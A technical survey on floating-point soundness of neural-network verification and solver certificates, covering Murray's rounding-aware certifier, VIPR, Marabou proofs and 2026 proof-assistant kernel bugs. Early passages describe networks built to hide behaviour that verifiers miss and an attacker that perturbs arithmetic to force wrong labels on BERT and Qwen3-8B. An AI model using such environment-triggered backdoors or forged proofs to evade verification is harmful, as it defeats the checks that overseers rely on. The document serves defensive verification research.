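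Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants have this gap, and argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute. Checking every order of addition separately is infeasible because there are three ways to add three numbers but 34,459,425 ways to add ten, and a unit that reads an MNIST picture adds 784.

They also tested well-known verifiers on MNIST networks designed to react to their computing environment. Accuracy was 98.11% in some environments and 0.11% in others. Every verifier missed this change in behaviour in the network that reacted to precision and in the hardest of the cases that depended on the order of summation. The hidden behaviour is triggered here by the machine that runs the network, rather than by a small change to the picture as in the attack by Zombori and colleagues. Ordinary testing could also miss the behaviour if the testers'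 machine doesn't trigger it.

### Are ordinary networks affected?

These networks were designed to fail, so we can't infer from them how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for failures in both ordinary and altered networks, using a certifier with no rounding of its own.

The certifier relies on a *Lipschitz constant*, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most Kd. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. If the margin m(x) is greater than Kε, it stays positive for every picture within distance ε of x. Each competing label has its own K, and the test must succeed for all of them. K has to cover the steepest change anywhere, so it usually overstates the change near a particular picture. This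 slack might absorb the network's rounding errors, as CROWN's slack did on Jia and Rinard's dimmed pictures.

To test this, Murray used a certifier that computes with exact fractions and that Tobler and colleagues formally proved correct in 2025. A counterexample is a certified picture and a second picture, within distance ε of it, that the network labels differently when running in single precision.

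Murray first searched for counterexamples of any radius. The search started from a test picture, used an attack program to find a version that the network labeled differently, and then repeatedly halved the gap between the two. Murray stopped after finding 30 counterexamples for each of three networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). Their radii were about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. In half precision the radii grew to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, and in double precision they shrank to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ or less.

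The next search was closer to normal use. It started from unaltered test pictures, used the standard radius for each network (0.3 for MNIST), and considered only second pictures in which each pixel has one of the usual 256 brightness levels. It found no counterexamples. It could have missed some, but the result is good evidence that real-number certificates are reliable for ordinary networks at these settings. Murray points out that they are reliable only because the rounding errors are tiny, and the certifier never checks that they are.

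Finally, Murray changed some of the networks' parameters so that the real-number function stayed almost the same but the rounding errors became about a million times larger. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test pictures correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures at radius 0.3, but the search found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. It refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. The true numbers of false certificates may be higher.

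The certifier's calculation is nearly identical before and after the change, so making it more precise can't help. The certifier needs a separate bound on the network's rounding errors.

### Adding a limit on the network's rounding

Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are, so the floating-point network isn't a Lipschitz function, and a larger K wouldn't solve the problem. Murray instead keeps the real-number K and calculates how far the floating-point margin can be from the exact one for every input within distance ε.

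The calculation starts with a single unit. If a unit adds n products, the rounding error is at most

γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny allowance for products close to zero. For small errors, γₙ is about nu. This bound holds for every order of summation. For 2⁵³ + 1 + 1, where only the two additions round, the corresponding bound is slightly more than 2. It gives a range around the exact sum that includes both 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, so it covers both rows of the table above.

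The errors then build up through the layers. Let D_ℓ be a limit on the total error after layer ℓ. It follows the rule

D_ℓ = α_ℓ D_(ℓ−1) + β_ℓ, with D₀ = 0.

The factor α_ℓ bounds how much the layer can enlarge an existing error, and β_ℓ bounds the rounding error the layer adds. Since larger numbers have larger rounding errors, β_ℓ depends on a bound on the size of the layer's inputs. The error formula fails if a number becomes too large for the format (overflow), so the certifier must rule this out for each layer before calculating that layer's error.

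At the last layer, the certifier converts these limits into two bounds on the error of the margin: E_centre for the picture x, and E_ball for every picture within distance ε. Write m̂ for the margin that the deployed network computes. For any picture x' within distance ε,

m̂(x') ≥ m(x') − E_ball
≥ m(x) − Kε − E_ball
≥ m̂(x) − E_centre − Kε − E_ball.

The first and last steps allow for rounding, and the middle one uses the Lipschitz constant. If the last line is positive, the computed margin is positive for every x', so the label can't change.

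For example, suppose the computed margin is 2, K is 5 and ε is 0.3. Subtracting Kε leaves 0.5. If the two error bounds are 0.1 and 0.15, subtracting them leaves 0.25, so the certificate is valid. If someone has altered the network so that the error bounds are in the thousands, the check fails.

Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate the searches had found, and it certified nothing at the standard radii on the altered networks. On ordinary networks, its strictness usually reduced the share of inputs certified only slightly. The table gives the share of test inputs each method certified for networks running in single precision. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

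| Dataset | Real-number certificate | With rounding bound | With bound and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

The last column uses an extra run of the network in double precision. The difference between the two runs, plus a small bound on the double-precision error, replaces the worst-case error at x. The double-precision run also shows how large the numbers inside the network are, which tightens the bound for the nearby pictures. These measurements recover much of the loss without weakening the guarantee.

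CIFAR-10 loses far more than the others because its input vectors are so long relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the real-number requirement Kε grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 vectors are about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST, and on average the rounding allowance for CIFAR-10 is slightly larger than Kε. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.2 percentage points. Width does have some effect. On HIGGS, widening the layers from 128 to 1,024 units raised the loss from 0.4 to 5.9 points, though measurements recovered about four-fifths of it.

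The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a preparation step of at most a few minutes for each network. ERAN, the verifier family that includes DeepPoly, also offers an analysis that accounts for single-precision rounding. On MNIST, ERAN's GPU version verified 90.5% of the pictures and Murray's certifier verified 95.2%, counting only pictures that the network also classified correctly. On the other four image datasets, ERAN verified at most 0.02%, while Murray's certifier verified between 17% and 78%. ERAN had to cover a smaller set of changes to each picture, which made its task easier in that respect.

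Precision is the main limit of Murray's method. In double precision, the rounding bound doesn't reduce the number of inputs certified, but in half precision the method certified none. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so nu is 1.5 in half precision, which makes the error bound larger than the sum of the products' absolute values. Many large networks run at half precision or below. The hardware that runs them often adds half-precision products in single precision, which makes the errors smaller, and Murray suggests modelling this in future work.

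### What Murray's certificate takes on trust

The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory behind the certifier, assuming ten facts about matrix norms and the axioms of Rocq's standard library. Nobody has formally verified the certifier that produced these results, a separate program of about 2,000 lines of Python. Its real-number part exactly reproduces the output of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier on three networks, and Murray reports careful audits of the part that handles rounding. A bug in the Python code could still produce a false certificate even though the theorem is true.

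The Rocq proof also covers only one order of summation. The claim that the bound holds for every order depends on a standard textbook result that Murray cites but didn't formalise.

The deployed machine must also round numbers the way the theory assumes. Murray found that TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, replaces extremely small numbers with zero in single and double precision, and has no supported setting to prevent this. Murray therefore ran the networks with other software. An extension of the theory covers TensorFlow's behaviour by slightly enlarging the error terms, but Rocq hasn't checked it. The theory doesn't yet cover networks with smooth activation functions, GPU routines that merge several operations, or special low-precision hardware.

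### Worst-case bounds on larger models

Rounding bounds that cover every order of arithmetic operations are harder to use on large models. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, calculated such bounds for a different purpose, to let customers check that a cloud provider ran the model they paid for. They bound the error of each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, separately because they consider it impractical to carry the bounds through a deep network. For language models, even these bounds were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the differences they measured between four types of GPU.

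They then simulated an attacker who changes each operation's result by at most its worst-case bound. On BERT-large, a text classifier, the attacker forced a chosen wrong label in 15% to 59% of attempts, depending on how close the original scores were. On the language model Qwen3-8B, 6% to 13% of attempts succeeded. The attacker never succeeded on ResNet-152, an image classifier.

Natural rounding errors are very unlikely to line up like this, but a proof that assumes only these worst-case bounds has to allow for it. On the inputs where the attack succeeded, the proof therefore couldn't establish the label even for the unchanged input. A proof for such models would need tighter bounds.

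One option is to assume that rounding errors are random and so partly cancel. For k operations, Yao and colleagues' bound then falls from about ku to about 4u√k, with at least 99.93% confidence. With 10,000 operations, that is 25 times smaller. Using this bound cut the attacker's success rate to zero on BERT-large and to at most 2.4% on Qwen3-8B. With limits measured on real GPUs, the attacker never succeeded, even when the limits were tripled. Neither method replaces a proof, because the random bound can fail, especially if someone has chosen the weights so that the errors add up instead of cancelling, and the measured limits describe only the GPUs and inputs in the sample.

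### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Developers can also reduce the number of environments that a proof has to cover. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B with these routines gave identical outputs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. The system in *LLM-42* instead generates text with the usual fast routines, checks it, and redoes anything that fails the check. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable answers.

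*DiFR* notes that batch-invariant routines give identical results only if the model, software and device stay the same. The method in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* also aims to remove the dependence on the device. For batches of up to 64 requests, it splits each sum based only on the sum's length and always adds the parts in the same order.

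Repeatability lets a verifier calculate interval bounds for the one order of operations that the network uses. This requires knowing that order, and Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, doesn't record enough detail. Repeatability also doesn't make a real-number proof true, since a network can give the same wrong answer every time.

Adding integers is exact as long as the total fits in the available space, so the order doesn't affect the result. *Quantised* networks store their weights, and often their intermediate results, as small integers. After adding up the products, the machine still has to rescale and round the total, and two GPU routines may do this differently. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) proposes rescaling only by powers of two. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two normally changes only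 its exponent, so the rescaling itself causes no rounding error.

A quantised network is a different function from the original, so it needs its own proof. That proof has to treat the rounding steps as part of the function, and any operations that remain in floating point need the same care as before. Quantisation can also make the network less accurate, and Szász notes that many studies have found considerable losses.

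### Verifying the program itself

The most direct remedy is to verify the code that will run. A network written in C specifies the precision and order of its operations, as long as the compiler preserves them. Software verifiers can then analyze its arithmetic bit for bit, with methods engineers already use on ordinary programs.

Manino and colleagues tested this approach with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. About half are safe. The correct answer is certain for most of the programs, either because of how the researchers built the problem or because they tried every possible 32-bit input. Eight verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, they gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest.

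Most of the wrong answers were false alarms. CBMC solved the most programs, 371, but also reported 121 errors that didn't exist. The only false proofs came from PeSCo, which declared ten unsafe networks safe. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, got 162 right and none wrong. An earlier version had given 295 wrong answers because of a bug in an algorithm unrelated to floating point, which the developers discovered only after they released the first version of the benchmark. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs but gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version solved 114 and gave none.

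Calls to the C mathematics library cause further trouble because functions such as the exponential can round differently between libraries. When the researchers supplied the source code of a specific library, almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on the affected programs disappeared.

Size remains the main obstacle. The average verifier solved 42% of the problems about a single small layer, but less than 10% of those in any category of complete networks. Manino and colleagues took their hardest problems from the VNN-COMP contest, whose tools prove properties over the real numbers. The average verifier solved 3% of those about control networks, and no verifier solved any of the 35 about networks that predict how physical systems move. The largest network in their benchmark is smaller than the smallest one Murray certified, which has 216,000 parameters.

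The translation into C also gave a small test of how often real-number verdicts hold for running code. Contest tools had found counterexamples for 208 of the translated problems. For two of those problems, none of the known counterexamples worked in the C version.

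## What does an independent check of a solver's answer add?

Exact arithmetic removes a solver's rounding errors but not its bugs. *Proof logging* guards against both. The solver writes every inference to a file as it works, and a small separate program replays the file and rejects it if any inference is invalid.

With an independent check, users need to trust the checker instead of the solver. They also need to know that the file describes the problem they meant to solve.

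*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) places its work in the tradition of *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula introduced in 1997. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that it is safe to run, and the user's machine checks the proof before running the program. Solvers for *SAT* problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, later adopted a similar practice. Szeider notes that they now routinely output proofs in a format called DRAT. Each line of a DRAT proof adds or deletes a clause, which is a condition such as "a is true or b is false", and the checker confirms that no addition turns a formula with solutions into one without. If the proof reaches a clause that nothing can satisfy, the original formula has no solution.

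Integer programs are harder to log because the solver's reasons for discarding a branch include multipliers it computed in floating point. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016) proposed the VIPR format for such logs in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*.

### A certificate in eight lines

A linear program needs only one list of multipliers as its certificate. For integer programs, short certificates may not exist at all, and a file that recorded everything a modern solver does would need a checker almost as complicated as the solver. Cheung and colleagues therefore flatten the search tree into a list of inequalities, each of which must follow from the problem and the earlier lines by one of four rules:

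- An *assumption* introduces the condition that defines a branch, such as x₂ ≤ 0.
- A *linear combination* multiplies earlier inequalities by stated fractions and adds them up.
- *Rounding* raises a lower bound such as 3.5 to 4 when the bounded expression can only be a whole number.
- *Unsplitting* combines the results of two branches that together cover every case, and drops the assumptions that defined them.

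Szeider gives the full certificate for the small problem from earlier, minimising 2x₁ + 3x₂ subject to the constraint 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4 (M below), with both variables 0 or 1. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses its direction.

| Line | Inequality | Reason | Depends on assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 7/2 | 3/2 × M − 5/2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | none |
| 2 | 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 4 | round line 1 | none |
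| 3 | x₂ ≤ 0 | assumption | line 3 |
| 4 | 0 ≤ −1/2 | 3/2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) − 1/2 × M + line 3 | line 3 |
| 5 | x₂ ≥ 1 | assumption | line 5 |
| 6 | 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 13/3 | 2/3 × M + 5/3 × line 5 | line 5 |
| 7 | 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 5 | round line 6 | line 5 |
| 8 | 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 5 | unsplit lines 4 and 7 | none |

Line 4 is a contradiction, so no solution has x₂ ≤ 0, and the bound in line 7 covers all remaining solutions. The file also contains the solution (1, 1), whose value is 5, so 5 is the minimum. A safety proof usually has to show that a problem has no solution, in which case the last line must be a contradiction that depends on no assumption.

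Suppose the solver wrongly discards the branch x₂ = 1. To finish its certificate, it must derive a contradiction from line 5 and the original constraints. No multipliers can produce one, because (1, 1) satisfies all of those inequalities, so whatever the solver writes there will fail the check. The check would also have failed at the leaf that SCIP wrongly discarded on AIM-200. It catches such an error whether rounding or a bug caused it.

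The checker that comes with the format, viprchk, does all its arithmetic in exact fractions. It recomputes each linear combination and tracks which assumptions each line depends on. Cheung and colleagues kept the rules simple so that others could write checkers without knowing how integer-programming solvers work.

Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023) took a different route to the same goal in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*. They translated VIPR's rules into logical formulas for SMT solvers to test, and proved that a problem with a valid certificate of infeasibility has no solution. A journal published the work in 2026, and Szeider reports that it uncovered ambiguities in VIPR's specification. To save memory, a VIPR file can specify when the checker may delete a line that no later line needs. Wood and colleagues object to this because a sceptical user can't check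 a deleted line.

SAT solving already has a checker, cake_lpr, that its developers formally proved correct. They wrote it in CakeML, a programming language with a formally verified compiler. Szeider (2026) recommends a formally verified checker for VIPR too, so that users would trust a proof assistant's kernel instead of the checker's code.

### Logging a cutting plane

VIPR has no special rule for most of the cutting planes that solvers use. Eifler and Gleixner (2023), in *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework*, explain that the format allows only elementary steps so that confidence in it stays high. A solver can still log such a cut by deriving it from those steps.

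For example, let x be a whole number and y a number that is at least 0, with x − y ≤ 0.5. The relaxation allows x = 0.5 and y = 0. The cut x ≤ 2y excludes that point but no allowed point where x is whole. The solver's proof first assumes that x ≤ 0 and adds −2y ≤ 0 to get x − 2y ≤ 0. It then assumes that x ≥ 1, doubles the original constraint to get 2x − 2y ≤ 1, and subtracts x ≥ 1 to get the same result. Since one of the two assumptions must hold for any whole x, a final step called unsplitting drops both. The proof of this cut takes five lines, and a solver may add thousands of cuts.

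If a solver uses a technique it cannot log, the certificate has a gap. In 2016, exact SCIP could log only two of its methods for computing a safe bound, project-and-shift and exact solving, so it could not use the quick box formula when producing a certificate. Hoen and Gleixner have outlined a way to complete partial certificates from a floating-point solver by searching again through the branches the solver wrongly discarded. Szeider's program Vorc avoids such gaps by writing the proof from its own branch-and-bound search and testing every line before adding it to the file.

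### How large are the files?

Cheung and colleagues measured how logging a certificate affects exact SCIP, using the same 107 problems that Hoen and Gleixner later used. They gave each problem an hour and limited the certificate to 10 gigabytes. Exact SCIP solved 77 problems without logging and 53 with it, and 17 of the logged runs stopped because the file reached the limit. Writing to disk took only about 7% of the solution time on the easy problems that finished. Losing the faster bound probably caused much of the remaining slowdown.

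Many lines in a certificate are unnecessary. In the eight-line certificate above, nothing uses lines 1 and 2. A companion program that deletes such lines cut the average file size by more than half. It shrank the certificate for the problem markshare1_1 from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes, because the first bound was already the best possible and the solver had spent the rest of its search looking for a solution that attained it.

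Harder problems have produced much larger files. Eifler, Gleixner and Pulaj (2018), in *Chvátal's Conjecture Holds for Ground Sets of Seven Elements*, used exact SCIP and VIPR to prove cases of an open conjecture. The conjecture is about collections of sets that contain every subset of each of their members. It states that among the largest possible groups of sets in such a collection, any two of which share an element, there is always one whose sets all share the same element. Eifler and colleagues wrote the search for a counterexample as an integer program, first in a plain formulation and then in an improved one that built in known theorems.

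| Problem | Exact solving | Certificate | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 easy test problems (average) | 48 s | 34 MB | 12 s |
| 13 difficult test problems (average) | 41 s | 15 MB | 5 s |
| Chvátal, seven elements, plain | 4,024 s | 21,000 MB | 1,258 s |
| Chvátal, seven elements, improved | 125 s | 163 MB | 29 s |

The first two rows, from Cheung and colleagues, give geometric means for problems that exact SCIP solved both with and without logging, measured after unnecessary lines were removed. In every row, checking took less than a third of the solving time. The certificate records the whole search, which limits the time saved.

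For eight elements, ordinary floating-point SCIP finished the improved version in about two hours and found no counterexample. Exact SCIP didn't finish within twelve hours, so there was no certificate to check. Eifler and colleagues claim a theorem for up to seven elements and say the result is highly likely to hold for eight.

The size of a certificate depends heavily on which solver writes it. Szeider compared Vorc with exact SCIP on 69 generated problems that both could certify, and Vorc's files were 14.4 times smaller on average. About half of that advantage came from using fewer lines and half from shorter lines, since SCIP often derives a line from many constraints. On problems with many dense constraints, SCIP's files were less than twice as large as Vorc's. On the standard problem decomp2, Vorc needed 1.5 megabytes and SCIP needed 186 megabytes. A smaller file may take longer to produce,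 however. On markshare_4_0, Vorc took 52 minutes to write one gigabyte, while SCIP wrote 4.8 gigabytes in ten minutes.

### Linear programs in the proof of the Kepler conjecture

A proof assistant can also replay a solver's certificates itself. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture uses linear programs as well as the nonlinear inequalities that Magron and colleagues worked on. Cheung and colleagues cite Flyspeck, the project that formalized Hales's proof, as a case where a proof checker verified such certificates.

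Linear programs are well suited to checking in a proof assistant. The assistant multiplies inequalities it has already accepted by the solver's multipliers and adds the results, which proves the bound as a theorem that later steps can use. The solver can work in floating point, as long as its multipliers are converted into exact numbers and the residual is accounted for.

A separate checker such as viprchk only confirms that a conclusion follows from the constraints in a file. A proof assistant also requires the constraints themselves to be theorems before anyone can use the conclusion, which would expose an error in copying them. This is slower because every addition has to pass through the proof assistant's kernel. Cheung and colleagues suggest that users who want this assurance could convert VIPR certificates into proofs for HOL Light, a proof assistant.

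### Proof trees for neural networks

Anyone can confirm a network verifier's counterexample by running the network, but when the verifier reports that none exists, the user usually gets no evidence. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) enabled the verifier Marabou to produce a proof in that case.

Marabou describes a network with linear equations, a lower and an upper limit for every variable, and the rule that links each ReLU's input to its output. It splits on whether a ReLU is on or off until the equations and limits in every branch contradict each other. In proof mode, it attaches a list of multipliers to each leaf of the resulting tree, as in Farkas' lemma. Multiplying the equations by these multipliers and adding them up gives an expression that must equal zero. If the largest value the limits allow for that expression is negative,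 the leaf is impossible.

Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two ReLUs. Its inputs are x₁, between 2 and 3, and x₂, between −1 and 1. The first ReLU receives b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and outputs f₁. The second receives b₂ = −2f₁, and its output is the output of the network. The claim is that this output never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof tree has three leaves:

- If the first ReLU is off, b₁ is at most 0. The equations give −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0, but the left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1.
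- If the first is on and the second is off, the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are on, f₁ = b₁ and b₂ is at least 0. The equations combine to −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0, but the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2.

As with the safe bound for linear programs, the multipliers don't have to be accurate, and a leaf whose total is −1 can tolerate a lot of error.

Marabou tightens its limits thousands of times during a search, and storing a separate proof for each new limit would take too much space. Isac and colleagues store just two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower limit and one for its upper limit. Whenever Marabou tightens a limit, it updates the corresponding list so that the multipliers derive the new limit directly from the limits at the start of the branch. Some tightenings rely on the ReLU rule instead of an equation. For example, if a ReLU's output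 is at most 5, so is its input. Marabou records these tightenings as lemmas, and the checker accepts only lemmas that match a fixed list of patterns.

### The 77 leaves that failed

Isac and colleagues tested this on four properties for each of 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Marabou reported that no counterexample existed for 113 of the 180 combinations. The proofs for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, and 77 leaves failed the check. The failures were spread over 16 proofs, most with only a few bad leaves. One proof had many more, and Isac and colleagues suspect that its equations contained very small coefficients.

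The failure rate, about 0.005%, is close to the rate of wrong decisions that Hoen and Gleixner found on their difficult problems, but here Marabou's conclusions were right and only its multipliers were too inaccurate to prove them. Isac and colleagues confirmed this by passing the 77 failed leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver that normally computes exactly, which proved every one impossible in under 20 seconds each. SMT solvers perform very badly on whole networks, but the leaves left after Marabou splits a problem are easy. Exact SCIP also uses a fast solver for most of the work and an exact one to finish it. If the exact solver logs its proof, the user can insert that proof at the failed leaf.

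*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the same experiment. It reports that Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 benchmarks and that Marabou's own checker passed more than 99.99% of the leaves. On the other 67 benchmarks, Marabou had not reported that the property holds, so it had nothing to certify, and the 113 therefore doesn't represent a 63% success rate.

Proof production added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking was usually considerably faster than solving. That overhead was measured against a slower version of Marabou, though, because Isac and colleagues had to turn off the methods of tightening limits that they couldn't yet log. The test networks were also small. In 2024 proof mode still didn't work with several features, including dividing a problem among processors. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, a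 2025 paper by Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, compares solvers and doesn't credit α,β-CROWN, the winner of the last two contests, with producing proof certificates.

Larger networks generally need larger proofs. The number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and better engineering can't always prevent this. Isac and colleagues point out that if every true property had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

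### A checker that rounds, and one that doesn't

Marabou's own checker is less independent than viprchk. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, it is part of Marabou's C++ code and computes in floating point. Isac and colleagues argue that it is numerically more stable than the verifier because it never divides, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Rounding will hardly change the verdict when the true total at a leaf is −1. But if the true total is positive and extremely close to zero, the checker may compute a negative number and accept a leaf that contains a real counterexample. A figure of 99.99% doesn't measure how many leaves were that close.

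Desmartin and colleagues removed this weakness by writing a new checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover that supports exact arithmetic. They used the prover to show that multipliers of the required form rule out a leaf, that the two branches of a ReLU split cover every case, and that all eight lemma patterns are valid. They have not yet combined these results into a single theorem that everything the checker accepts is true.

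Marabou's own checker and the Imandra checker both accepted the proofs for all 90 tested properties of a network that steers a small robot, so rounding had caused no false acceptance in this sample. Marabou took about 0.92 seconds on average to solve a problem and write its proof. Its own checker then needed about 0.05 seconds, and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long.

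A rigorous check may not have to take 2,000 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues believe that much of the slowdown comes from data structures they chose for being easy to reason about, and they expect faster ones to help. Another option is to use floating-point arithmetic with outward rounding to compute an upper bound on each leaf's total. Only leaves whose bound wasn't negative would then need to be checked with fractions. Most of Marabou's leaves would probably pass, since so few failed even the ordinary check. Cheung and colleagues suggest a similar approach for VIPR, where it could also shrink the files.

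### Did the checker receive the right problem?

A checker starts from the constraints it receives and cannot detect whether they describe the right system. In Eifler and colleagues' work on Chvátal's conjecture, a bug in the code that generated the integer program could have led to a valid certificate for the wrong problem. To guard against this, they wrote a second program, in the proof assistant Coq, that builds the constraints independently and compares them with those in the certificate file. The Coq program ran in under five seconds.

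The comparison shows that the file contains the intended integer program, but human readers must still check the ordinary written proof that this program captures the conjecture. That proof matters here because the improved formulation deliberately excludes some possible counterexamples, on the grounds that an equivalent one would remain.

Marabou has a similar gap because its certificate doesn't cover preprocessing, which merges equal variables, removes constants and replaces some ReLUs with linear equations before proof production starts. A mistake there like the one in SCIP's simplification routine could invalidate the result without causing any leaf to fail the check.

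Developers usually train the network in one program and then convert it to ONNX for the verifier, a step that Cordeiro and colleagues describe as largely manual and unverified. ONNX doesn't define its operations precisely enough to settle disputes. For example, its entry for convolution, a basic operation in image networks, describes the calculation in a single sentence without a formula. A proof about the ONNX file applies to the original network only if both compute the same function. Extending the proof to the deployed network also requires accounting for rounding.

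The user also has to translate the property into VNN-LIB, the format verifiers read. VNN-LIB can only express a search for a bad input, so the user has to negate "every input is safe" by hand. A robustness property that fits on one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in this format. If the user reverses one inequality, the verifier may correctly prove that an irrelevant set of inputs is empty. With two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, users write the property in a readable form and a compiler generates the low-level version. This makes such mistakes less likely, but the compiler also has to be correct.

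Sometimes the original requirements are wrong. Titolo's *Taming Floating-Point Rounding Errors with Proofs* describes work on the algorithm that aircraft use to encode the positions they broadcast to one another. Pilots and manufacturers had reported wrong positions. Researchers proved that the official requirements couldn't guarantee the intended precision, even with exact arithmetic, and then tightened them until the algorithm was correct in exact arithmetic. A straightforward floating-point version could still give wrong positions, so they rewrote the formulas and proved a double-precision program correct. Titolo's team has since automated part of this work with PRECiSA, a tool that bounds a program's rounding errors and, for each bound, writes a certificate that the proof assistant PVS can check.

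## Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

Certificates like PRECiSA's are only as reliable as the proof assistant that checks them, and proof assistants have bugs. In 2026, people working with AI models found more than a dozen ways to make Rocq, Lean or a separate Lean checker accept a proof of a false statement. The bugs in Lean's kernel only affect proofs built to exploit them, so they cast little doubt on theorems that people proved in good faith. They matter more when a safety proof comes from a supplier who wants it to pass.

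### What a kernel does

Users of a proof assistant rarely write out every logical step. They run *tactics*, programs that search for the missing steps, and the kernel then checks the completed proof against the rules of the logic. If a bug in a tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. A solver and a checker divide the work in the same way.

In Lean and Rocq, a proof is an expression in a small programming language, and the statement it proves is the expression's type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose f proves "A implies B", g proves "B implies C" and a proves A. Then g(f(a)) proves C, and the kernel confirms this by checking that f receives a proof of A and g a proof of B. The kernel would reject f(g(a)), because g needs a proof of B and a is a proof of A.

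Developers try to keep the kernel small because a short program has fewer places for mistakes, and other people can read it or write a second version. People disagree about how much it has to contain. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) criticises Lean and Rocq for building recursive data types and functions into the kernel. The proof assistant Isabelle derives them from a few basic axioms, in code outside the kernel, where a mistake can't create a contradiction. Several past soundness bugs in Rocq came from the kernel's handling of recursive functions.

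A single mistake in the kernel can be enough to prove anything. Suppose the kernel accepts proofs of both P and "not P". We can conclude "P or Q" from P, whatever Q is. Since we also have "not P", Q must be true, even if Q is the claim that a reactor never overheats. Proof assistants have a statement called False, which should have no proof and which implies every other statement. A mistake that allows a proof of False can therefore do more damage than a rounding error, which usually invalidates only one certificate.

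The trusted base includes more than the kernel. A compiler translates the kernel into machine code, a runtime manages its memory, a library handles whole numbers too large for the processor to handle directly, and the processor has to run all of this correctly. According to the Lean 4.34.0 release notes (2026), versions of the big-number library GMP before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean unsound in rare cases, so Lean now requires a newer version. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a memory error in the runtime that came to light in April 2026, when malformed files were fed to a program with a formal correctness proof. The proof didn't cover the runtime code that read the files, which contained the error.

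### The search for bugs in 2026

Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False in several kernels. The search found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda (a separate Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust) and none in Lean's official kernel.

The official kernel's clean result turned out to be weak evidence. In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in the kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the 4.32.1 release notes of Lean (2026), exploiting the bug requires a malicious *metaprogram*, code that runs inside Lean while it builds a project. Such code already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted if it ran in the same process as the kernel, so the bug gave attackers little new ability.

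The next bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

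*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel rewrites certain nested data types into a simpler form, and the rewriting could drop part of a definition before the kernel had checked it. Nanoda did check that part, but had a separate bug in how it checked a type's name. The disproof took an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted and put it in the part of the definition that the official kernel didn't check.

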